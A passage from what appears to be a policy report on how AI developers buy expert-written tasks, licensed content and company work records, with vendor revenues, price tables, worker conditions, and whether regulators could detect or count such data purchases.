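The third copy would help show whether the experts' value lies in setting the problems or in defining success. The compute budget for the copies that use AI-written material has to include the compute used to generate it. New experts who did not contribute to the training data would then write test tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and grade the answers without knowing which copy produced them. If the developer used the same model judge for training and testing, a copy that had only learned to score well with that judge would look better than it was.

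Next, the developer would give the second copy more and more compute until it caught up with the first, if it ever did. The extra compute needed would measure the value of the human data in FLOP, the unit that the laws already use. If the second copy needed three times the compute, for example, a regulator could treat the expert data as equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in compute in that field. If it never caught up, no adjustment to a compute threshold could fully account for the data.

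Comparing expert-written tasks with AI-written ones would take a large but feasible experiment. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of their training text to learn how removing duplicates, filtering and AI rewriting affect the value of additional compute. The task comparison would need far fewer models, but each would have to be bigger, because small models would fail nearly all of the tasks.

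The hardest part would be choosing the model that writes the AI-made tasks. Today's best models have learned from years of expert demonstrations and rubrics, so the tasks they write contain some of that expertise. A fair test needs a task-writing model that was never trained on the proprietary data. Otherwise, if the first two copies performed equally well, the result would show only that a developer who has already bought the expertise doesn't need to buy it again.

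## What developers spend on commissioned data, and who produces it

AI developers rarely publish what they pay for expert tasks and rubrics. Most available figures come from vendors' documents for investors, leaked budgets and interviews with people in the industry. They cover different periods and measure different things, but they give a rough idea of the scale.

### What the vendors earn

The best-documented vendor is Mercor, the company that Foody runs. The Information, a technology news site, saw Mercor's financial documents in July 2026. Customers paid Mercor $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about $361 million. About 91% of that $614 million, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic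 and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

A Chinese summary of that report, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), adds that Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $409 million for the half-year. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% last year to 33% in the second quarter. Its annualized revenue, a month's revenue multiplied by 12, was $2 billion in June. That means June brought in about $167 million, nearly twice the monthly average of the previous five months. Mercor expected annualized revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

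Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025. It has since raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to TrustList. That valuation is ten times its annualised revenue in June, or 30 times what it keeps after paying its contractors.

In Mercor's three-to-one ratio of inference to salaries, "salaries" almost certainly refers only to Mercor's own staff. If it included the $409 million paid to contractors, inference would have cost over $1.2 billion in six months, twice what customers paid. If staff and inference together had used up the whole third of revenue left after paying contractors, inference would have cost about $150 million. So unless Mercor was losing a lot of money, it still spent far more on people than on inference.

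Surge AI, the vendor behind the computer-shop experiment, was the larger company not long ago. Its revenue was $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), and it has set up a separate group to build environments. Scale AI led the trade before either of them. In June 2025 Meta hired Scale's founder and paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That price implies the whole company was worth about $29 billion, but Scale then lost contracts with Google and OpenAI, so the figure is a poor guide to its present business. Turing and Handshake, two other established data providers, have also moved from selling human-labelled data to selling environments, according to Barber and Denain.

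### Why the revenues can't be added up

It is tempting to add these numbers together and call the result the industry's size. Set side by side, they turn out to measure different things:

| Vendor | Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Everything customers paid |
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026 | One month's revenue times 12 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | One year's revenue |
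| Scale AI | About $29 billion | June 2025 | Value implied by Meta's purchase |

Annualised revenue figures are the easiest to misread because they are projected from the latest month, so for a fast-growing company they can be well above what customers have paid over a year. Mercor's had passed $450 million by September 2025, up from $100 million in March, but customers paid it only about $361 million in all of 2025.

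Vendors also report revenue without subtracting what they pay the people who do the work. Mercor defended this in TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* as a common practice that Surge and Scale also follow. The gross figure is the right one for estimating what developers spend, because developers pay the whole amount. But adding vendors' figures together counts some spending twice, because vendors also buy from each other. *Feeding the machine*, an account of the trade, describes Scale asking Mercor for a thousand coders. If a developer paid Scale $10 million for a coding project and Scale paid Mercor $6 million of it for engineers, the two vendors would report $16 million in combined revenue, although the developer spent only $10 million.

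Some of the revenue is unrelated to training frontier models. About 9% of Mercor's revenue came from other customers, and vendors sell tests of finished models as well as training data. One employee of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Prime Intellect runs an open hub of environments for smaller developers, and part of its revenue comes from selling the computing power to run them.

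Vendor revenue excludes what developers make themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, and both xAI and Anthropic have advertised for people to build environments. By working in-house, a developer avoids the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities confidential. Developers also partner with software companies, as Anthropic has with Benchling, whose products biologists use. Barber and Denain think these partners probably often help build environments or tasks. If so, that help may not be recorded as a data purchase.

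Given these numbers, Depue's estimate of about $7 billion a year for all vendors is at least plausible. Mercor's June rate would be more than a quarter of that total.

### What the developers budget

Figures from buyers would avoid the double counting, but there are few. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments during the following year. That figure is for spending under discussion, not recorded spending, and it excludes other kinds of data, such as ratings.

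Anthropic disclosed its compute spending in October 2026, when it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. An amended filing, summarised by the research firm Sacra, added $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Neither the EconoTimes article nor Sacra's summary gives a figure for training data.

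Half of the $1 billion, set against the first half of 2026, comes to 5.6% of the compute bill. A full year is a better match, since the plan ran from about October 2025 to September 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the last nine months of that period. The remaining quarter, the last of 2025, probably cost between $2.0 billion and $3.4 billion, because those were roughly the bills for the quarters on either side of it. So:

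data ÷ compute ≈ $1 billion ÷ ($18.8 billion + $2.0 to 3.4 billion) ≈ 4.5 to 4.8%

This ratio understates data spending relative to training compute, because Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense also includes the cost of serving paying customers. If half of that expense were for research and training (a guess, since the summaries don't divide it), the ratio would double to about 9%.

The periods match better for OpenAI. It planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025, according to ForkLog. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for its research and development (R&D) compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, which was therefore around $9.5 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives $19.18 billion for all of OpenAI's R&D in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, its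 main supplier of computing power. If most of that payment was for compute, the two estimates of R&D compute spending agree fairly well.

| Spending on data | Spending on compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: $1 billion discussed, October 2025 to September 2026 | $21–22 billion, including serving customers | Just under 5% |
| OpenAI: $1 billion planned, 2025 | About $9.5 billion on R&D compute | About 11% |
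| OpenAI: $1 billion planned, 2025 | $10.59 billion in R&D payments to Microsoft | About 9% |
| All foundation-model makers: $559 million paid to Mercor, first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion at Anthropic alone, including serving customers | About 6% |

The last row compares Mercor's sales with Anthropic's compute bill, but it is the only row in which both figures are actual payments. Even if Anthropic had bought everything that Mercor sold to model makers in those six months, it would have cost about a sixteenth of Anthropic's compute bill.

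The largest developers seem to spend about 5% to 10% as much on commissioned data as on compute. Data can be important despite its low price, but the low price makes spending a poor way for a regulator to detect its use. A frontier developer's compute spending alone exceeds a threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion of R&D, regardless of what the developer buys from experts.

Data's share of the budget isn't obviously rising either. ForkLog reports that OpenAI expected its $1 billion in annual data spending to grow about 52% a year, reaching $8 billion by 2030, while its R&D compute was projected to double in a single year. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes another OpenAI forecast, in which the cost of acquiring training data would fall from $500 million to $200 million a year. The two forecasts may cover different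 kinds of data or date from different times. If they cover the same thing, OpenAI reversed its view on whether it would need more or less human-made data. Depue's projection of over $100 billion a year for all labs would require much faster growth than the $8 billion forecast.

Developers may not know precisely how much they spend on data. Stephanie Palazzolo, writing for The Information, reports that a central team at OpenAI manages relationships with data vendors, while at labs such as Anthropic teams or even individual researchers often sign their own contracts. The smaller contracts run from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, so a start-up can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue. Palazzolo doubts that many of these start-ups will last, because they seem to have nothing that a competitor couldn't copy. A regulator that kept a list of vendors would have to revise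 it often.

### What the money buys

Barber and Denain asked their interviewees about prices. Several agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 for a single task:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–$2,000 |
| An especially complex software engineering task | $20,000 (rare) |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
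| A contract with one developer | Often six to seven figures a quarter |

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave the price of the simple website copy, and one interviewee gave the figure for Slack. Exclusive rights cost extra.

These prices are consistent with what vendors pay experts. If an expert on $45 an hour takes eight hours to write a task, the vendor pays $360 and charges the customer about $540, assuming it keeps a third of the price. With a specialist on $120 an hour, the same eight hours would bring the price to $1,440. Paying a second expert to check that the task can be solved could raise that above $2,000.

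A budget of $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or five million at $200 each. Even the smaller number exceeds the roughly 390,000 tasks at which practice alone would put the earlier example's 100-billion-parameter model over the EU's compute threshold. A large developer that bought tasks on this scale and had its model practise on all of them would therefore use so much compute that regulators would almost certainly notice.

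Data can cost far more relative to compute for a single task than in developers' overall budgets, where the ratio is 5 to 11%. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu estimate that practising on a task takes $2,400 of compute over five training runs, so a task bought for $200 to $2,000 costs between 8% and 83% as much as the compute spent on it. The gap must exist partly because developers also spend heavily on pre-training, experiments and serving customers, none of which uses these tasks. The $2,400 is based on the retail price of tokens, which is probably higher than what the compute costs the developer.

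For a small developer, data can cost more than compute. At the prices above, the 1,000 tasks on which Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6 would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, plus the cost of the simulated shop. Training on them took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, on the assumptions used earlier, which would cost less than $300 to rent at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The actual cost would be higher because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, but even at the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assume, it would be about $24,000. The tasks would therefore cost at least eight times as much as the compute, and possibly thousands of times more.

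A company that starts from an open model can thus spend most of its money on expertise and stay far below any compute threshold. Mercor expects more customers of this kind. According to 茄子, it told investors that AI start-ups and large corporations would together bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028, and that the foundation-model companies' share would fall below a third by 2030. Vendors' forecasts to investors tend to be optimistic, and Mercor has good reason to look less dependent on a few buyers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Even if the forecast is only partly right, a growing share of expert data will go to companies that no compute threshold covers.

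### How many people do the work

Mercor advertises a network of more than five million experts, and Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Most of these people have registered but may never have worked. About 0.6% of Mercor's five million work on its platform in a given week, calculated from the figure of about 30,000 professionals given by 科技迷M (2026) in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), the Chinese version of a report based on interviews with more than 30 data workers.

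Many of Mercor's 30,000 contractors work part-time. Foody acknowledged in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that some keep their day jobs and submit data on the side. Their pay is a starting point for estimating how much full-time labour they supply. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day in total. This fits the financial documents, since two-thirds of June's annualised revenue comes to about $3.7 million a day.

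- Pay per week: 7 × $4 million = $28 million
- Pay per contractor: $28 million ÷ 30,000 ≈ $930 a week
- Hours per contractor: about 21 a week at an average of $45 an hour, or 10 at $90
- Full-time equivalents at 40 hours a week: about 16,000 at $45 an hour, or 8,000 at $90

The average hourly rate is uncertain. Mercor advertised a starting rate of $45 for copywriting, and about 80% of contractors at Labelbox, another vendor, earn $90 or less. If the average is between $45 and $90, the five million experts would be equivalent to between 8,000 and 16,000 full-time workers.

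This workforce could supply the 10,000 working days in the earlier example, enough to write 10,000 tasks with graders, in about one day. If the other vendors in Depue's $7 billion paid out revenue in the same way, the whole industry would employ the equivalent of roughly 27,000 to 54,000 full-time workers. It probably employs more, because some vendors still commission a lot of cheaper work.

### From labelling to professional work

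Older data work needed many more people, with much less training. *Feeding the machine* describes how Scale reached a valuation of nearly $14 billion by building a global workforce, several hundred thousand strong, that labelled material for early chatbots, online shops and self-driving cars. When developers began teaching chatbots to program, Scale needed software engineers instead, and Foody took the request for a thousand coders as a sign that the industry was changing. Until then, Mercor had been a recruitment platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies.

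Developers paid programmers and later professionals from other fields, and the job advertisements now go well beyond law and finance. 科技迷M lists chefs, wildlife conservation scientists, archivists, private detectives, police captains and rental-counter clerks, and one recruiter wanted an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language.

Much of the work consists of writing ideal answers and rubrics, and rating other people's rubrics. Some workers also write out each step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The most elaborate projects simulate whole companies. Mercor puts lawyers, consultants or bankers into teams with their own email, calendars and chat, and asks each team to produce a hundred or more documents about an invented piece of business, such as a mining company considering whether to go into data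 centres. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model can't do. One worker recalled spending 16 hours a day for several days on the documents. One team was called "management consulting world no. 133", so there may be many such simulations.

Tasks that defeat the model, which workers call "stumpers", are getting harder to write. A model may pass a physics exam and then recommend changing trains between two lines that never meet, but finding such weaknesses takes time and imagination. Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* reports that the labs are having difficulty with expert teaching as models improve. ForkLog reports that early projects needed only a student's knowledge, but labs now look for people from organisations such as NASA.

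Some data work is still routine labelling. One worker, a former online tutor whose employer had replaced him with a chatbot, listened to one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped speaking. Only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, are experts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

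The headline counts don't show where the workers live. The older labelling workforce was spread across the world, while the professional jobs often depend on American credentials and institutions. Surge advertises litigators who have appeared before the Supreme Court, and one screenwriter found Mercor through a Facebook group for members of the Writers Guild of America. PYMNTS notes that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States.

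### Pay and working conditions

The rates that make headlines are high:

| Worker | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 |
| Copywriter (Mercor) | From $45 |

Few people earn the top rates. At Labelbox, about 20% of contractors make more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% make more than $120, according to ForkLog, which expected rates for the best experts to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months. Almost every worker in the Chinese report said that as a project went on, pay fell, requirements grew and the time allowed per task shrank. Katya, a former journalist whose content marketing work had largely gone to ChatGPT, lost her first Mercor project within days of starting. A later, nearly identical project was harder and paid $8 an hour less.

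Vendors can do this because they have plenty of applicants. Handshake also runs a job site for people early in their careers. In August 2025, the site had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each posting drew 26% more applications. Handshake now directs some of those job-seekers to data work.

Workers usually don't know whose model they are training. Projects have code names, and the customer is called only "the client". Workers who work out who the customer is aren't allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, they can say little more than that they provide expertise in a certain field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some are so afraid of dismissal that they avoid even the code names online, calling a project named Raven "Poe", for example. Vendors also guard this information from one another. Scale has sued Mercor, alleging that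 a former employee took more than 100 confidential documents about its customer strategies. For a government, this means that the people who know most about what a model was trained on often don't know which model it was, and their contracts forbid them to discuss the work.

Many contractors have to install monitoring software. One program, Insightful, times their work to the second and records what they do on their computers. If they stop typing for a few minutes, it prompts them to confirm that they are still working, and time it classes as unproductive may come off their pay. The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI, which every data vendor forbids because customers are paying for human judgement.

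Pressure to work fast distorts these records, which a regulator could otherwise use to see how many expert hours went into a model's training data. Chris, a television writer, switched the timer off while reading instructions so that he would appear faster, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the limit, so his records show fewer hours than he worked. A retail specialist's time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a task that they would fail, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Her records don't show that chatbots did part of the work.

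## Licensing deals, settlements and purchased work records

Developers also pay for material that people produced for some other purpose, such as news articles, forum posts, books and office email. A contract for such material can include several rights:

- access, which lets the developer receive the material, perhaps as a live feed
- display, which lets a model quote or summarise it in answers
- training, which lets the developer adjust a model's parameters on it
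- exclusivity, which stops the seller from supplying competitors

A chatbot with access and display rights can look up this morning's news and give a better answer, but only training changes what the underlying model has learned.

### News archives and live news

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed one of the best-known early deals in 2024. OpenAI agreed to pay it $250 million over five years, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), an interview with Rob Kelly, who keeps a spreadsheet of such deals. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) describes a three-year deal from this March in which Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, about the same annual rate. News Corp sold to both companies, so neither can have bought full exclusivity. Prices are lower in smaller markets. *Who's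 suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI pays $5 million a year to the publisher of the Times of India and $3 million a year to the Indian Express Group.

Some licences also end lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. The New York Times is still suing OpenAI, and Kelly thinks it went to court quickly because it had learned what its content was worth from an earlier $100 million deal with Google.

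By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while only 40 to 50% of deals now emphasise it. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Kelly doesn't think developers have run out of training material, since phones and cameras record more of the world every year. But he sees the money moving toward what happens when a model answers a question.

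Anthropic's first licence from a digital news publisher fits this pattern. On the night of the November 2026 midterm elections, Claude gave users current polling data credited to the Associated Press (AP). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal covered that data and doesn't mention AP's archive. In August, media executives had said that Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Paying AP doesn't contradict that view, because no earlier web crawl could have contained election-night numbers.

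It is also easier to price the use of an article in an AI product's answer than its use in training. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo recently became the first company to take a collective licence that pays publishers according to how much an AI product uses their work and whether it credits them. It is much harder to calculate what one article contributed to a trained model. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, give this as one reason why developers couldn't license everything in a training set. They prefer individual deals, together with a clear rule that training on public data is legal.

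A single news archive probably adds little to a frontier model's general ability. A newspaper that published 200 articles a day for 50 years, at 1,000 tokens each, would have about 3.7 billion tokens. That is 0.02% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta seems to have used for Llama 3. Good reporting may improve a model more per token than an average web page does, but the difference would have to be very large for one archive to matter much.

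### Forum posts and user content

Forum posts are a more likely source of skills, because people use forums to explain how to do things. Reddit licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the total value of those deals at hundreds of millions of dollars. Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which would include licensing fees, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% from a year earlier but only about 5% of total revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*).

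Investors had hoped for another licensing deal, and Reddit's shares fell 21% in a day when it announced none with its July results. Reddit's executives want future deals to bring visitors as well as fees, by having chatbots credit Reddit and link to it. They have good reason to want more visitors, since visits from search engines are falling and Reddit has warned that its daily audience could shrink by more than a tenth.

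A platform can also get training data from its users without buying a licence. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), the software-hosting platform GitHub changed its terms in March 2026 so that it could train on individual users' interactions with its Copilot programming assistant unless they opted out. GitHub says it doesn't train on the private projects it stores, so an AI developer who wants those has to get them from their owners.

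### What the authors' settlement paid for

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers is the largest known recovery in a US copyright case, but it isn't a licence. Authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use, but that a jury should decide the claims over more than seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. Anthropic settled before trial. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval*, an announcement by the authors' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser.

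The damages US law allows explain why Anthropic might pay so much. Hwang and Levine put them at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional. The settlement lists 482,460 works, so a jury could in principle have awarded between $362 million and $72 billion.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that copyright holders claimed 440,490 of the listed works. After legal fees and other costs, about $1.378 billion remains, or $3,127 per claimed work. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally split this equally with their publishers. Several appeals have followed, mostly over lawyers' fees.

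The settlement resolves past claims over the listed works. Silicon Canals points out that the settlement gives Anthropic no permission for future conduct and leaves open claims over later activity and Claude's outputs. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out are suing separately.

Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have trained on copies it had bought legally. At an assumed $20 each, one copy of every listed book would have cost less than $10 million. Nearly all of the $1.5 billion settlement therefore went toward ending a legal dispute and didn't make Claude more capable. If counted as data spending, the settlement would exceed the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on RL environments, although the environments would do far more for its next models.

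### Records of real work

Company records are more promising as training material because they show how people get work done. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows what they changed. A data vendor could reconstruct the office as it was when the ticket arrived, ask a model to fix the login, and base the grader on the engineers' solution.

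The largest known sale of work records involved Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the airline's internal records at a bankruptcy auction with a $10 million bid, beating Mercor's $7.5 million, according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*. Early reports described 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 30 million lines of code. A court filing in November raised the first two figures to about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, and added 91 million files. At those volumes, Google paid less than half a cent per item.

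The sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google left out 97.5 million passenger profiles, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). The flight attendants' union and 121 federal lawmakers objected to the sale of employees' data. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that Google then agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, to have an independent assessor check that the remaining data no longer identified individuals, and not to try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November.

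Most sellers are much smaller:

| Seller | Price paid or offered | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Typical closed start-up | $10,000–$100,000 | Code, chats, emails and documents |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | About $25,000, plus probably $15,000 still to come | Code, then workspace files and chats |
| Warmly, a start-up that refused | Up to $300,000 | Chats, code, documents and meeting transcripts |
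| Operating companies approached by brokers | $350,000–$1.8 million | Emails, documents, chats and support tickets |
| Spirit Airlines | $10 million | Emails, chats, files and code |

Miskell sold through SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups close down. The company has handled more than 150 data sales since April, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), and it expects to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. Turing, a data vendor, buys code and internal documents directly from defunct companies in fields including finance and pharmaceuticals. Google has also offered to pay some Android developers for their apps' code under a non-exclusive licence, at prices it hasn't published.

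The trade is growing quickly. Protege, which helps companies prepare their data for sale, handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Some brokers tell companies that AI labs spend more than $45 billion on private data, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). That figure is over six times Depue's estimate of what labs pay data vendors each year, and the brokers who quote it are trying to persuade companies to sell.

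Nobody has published good evidence of how much these records improve a model, and MIT Technology Review notes that no company has released tests comparing them with other training data. Volume is a poor guide to their value. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge AI's work on training environments, says one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. Someone also has to turn the records into tasks and graders. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, Google could have commissioned 5,000 to 50,000 finished tasks for $10 million, so it presumably expected the Spirit archive to be worth at least as much as those tasks.

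Purchased work records add little to training compute. If Spirit's 1.9 billion emails average 200 tokens, training a 100-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.3% of the EU's threshold. A start-up's records would add far less, and even a small developer could afford them at $40,000.

### Why some companies refuse to sell

Warmly's founder received Mercor's offer eight days after announcing that another company would buy the business. He or she turned down that offer and several others. A company that sells its files may expose customers' information, trade secrets or, in medicine, patients' records. It may also have trouble proving that it owns everything in the files, because dozens of people can contribute to one code base.

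Large, successful companies also have a commercial reason not to share their data. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody gives Goldman Sachs as an example of a company that wouldn't want models to automate its business. AI labs therefore hire people who used to work at such companies. Foody argues that employees own the knowledge in their heads, and says Mercor tells contractors not to upload former employers' documents. But he concedes that "there are things that happen" with so many contractors. Mercor has also advertised for start-up founders or technology chiefs who could authorise access to a large working code base, and says a few have accepted.

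These refusals limit what models can learn from. Many of the records on sale come from failed companies, so they may not show how to run a business well. Developers who want to know how a leading bank values companies still have to pay bankers to demonstrate it.

### Partnerships with software companies

Some companies have more to gain by cooperating. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's partnership with Benchling and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. A software company knows its product's interface and unusual cases better than an outside vendor does, so it could help an AI developer build realistic practice tasks and check the results. The terms of these partnerships aren't public.

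These companies probably act differently from Goldman Sachs because they sell tools an AI agent would use, while a bank sells work an agent might replace. Amazon has taken the opposite approach to Shopify, suing the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocking most agents from its site. A developer can copy an uncooperative company's website, but without the company's help in making the copy accurate.

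### How the figures become public

What outsiders know about a deal depends largely on who the seller is:

| Deal | Public figure | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's licences | Part of $48 million a quarter | Letter to shareholders |
| People Inc.'s licence to Meta | Part of $52.7 million a quarter | Earnings call |
| Bloomsbury's share of the Anthropic settlement | About $1,500 for each of 14,087 titles, before fees | Notice to investors |
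| Spirit's sale to Google | $10 million | Bankruptcy court notice |
| News Corp's licence to Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Press report |
| Condé Nast's licence to Meta | None | Two people who knew of a staff meeting |
| AP's licence to Anthropic | None | Two people familiar with the deal |

Publicly traded companies have to report their income, and a bankrupt company needs a court's approval to sell its assets. The price and purpose of the Spirit sale became public through that court process, as Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models* reports. AI developers have published much less about the data they buy.

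Even the securities filings give only rough figures. People Inc., a magazine publisher, calls its Meta licence an "all-you-can-eat" deal, but reports the income as part of $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue, which also includes money from Apple News. Such a figure is enough for an investor to judge whether licensing matters to the publisher, but not for a regulator to determine which articles Meta received or whether it trained on them.

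Private sales of work records leave much less public evidence, although they are more likely than most news deals to improve what a model can do. The public knows about Mercor's offer to Warmly because the founder refused it and the press reported it. If he had accepted, neither company would have had to announce the sale to investors or ask a court to approve it.

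## Whether proprietary data can be detected, counted and contained

If Warmly's founder had accepted Mercor's offer, the sale would have left a contract, a payment and a large file transfer. A government can demand records that journalists never see, so it may be able to detect a private deal. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute suits regulation because governments can detect it, count it and keep people from using it, and because a few suppliers control it. They gave data low or medium grades on all four properties, but they graded every kind of data together, and data that experts make to order might score higher.

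### Traces of the work

Companies have to find and pay people to produce expert data, and job advertisements are one public sign of this hiring. Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, used them to infer what Chinese labs were planning. But an advertisement doesn't show whether anyone took the job, or which model was trained on the work.

Journalists have also traced part of the trade without legal powers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises an 11 November investigation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The investigation connected nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery, with work for Chinese labs. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee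 had made purchases, without identifying the goods. ChinaTalk cautioned that its evidence varied from vendor to vendor and didn't show that all nine had sold environments. So reporters could often find out who was dealing with whom, but much less often what they were trading.

A regulator with access to invoices would learn more, at least about outside purchases. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, says that OpenAI is building an in-house data team to depend less on vendors. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it was founded. Payroll records would list these people but not the tasks they wrote. Google could leave even fewer traces, because it already owns Sheets, Docs and Maps and doesn't need to buy copies of them. Its product managers can also see how hundreds of millions of people use the originals.

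Subcontracting also hides work, because the developer's accounts would show only the first contract. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of AI model data") describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan, about $700,000, that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. Huxiu also reports that some vendors list experts who lend only their names, and that some count gambling turnover as revenue. An auditor would therefore have to check the people and payments as well as the paperwork.

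Larger data programmes are easier to find. A developer that spends $1 billion on data will have thousands of workers and many suppliers, but it will almost certainly be above the compute thresholds already. A small company that wants 1,000 excellent tasks in one field needs about 8,000 hours of work, or four people for a year. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not a four-person team, so data purchases by developers below the thresholds are also the easiest to hide.

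### Four ways to count the same work

Suppose a regulator finds two datasets and wants to know which is larger. In this invented example, accountants wrote 1,000 long demonstrations, and surgeons wrote 2,500 short tasks with rubrics. The accountants spent 10 hours on each item and were paid $45 an hour, while the surgeons spent three hours on each and were paid $120 an hour. The vendor kept a third of the price in both cases.

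| Unit | Accountants' demonstrations | Surgeons' tasks | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 10 million | 2 million | Accountants' |
| Items | 1,000 | 2,500 | Surgeons' |
| Expert hours | 10,000 | 7,500 | Accountants' |
| Price | $675,000 | $1.35 million | Surgeons' |

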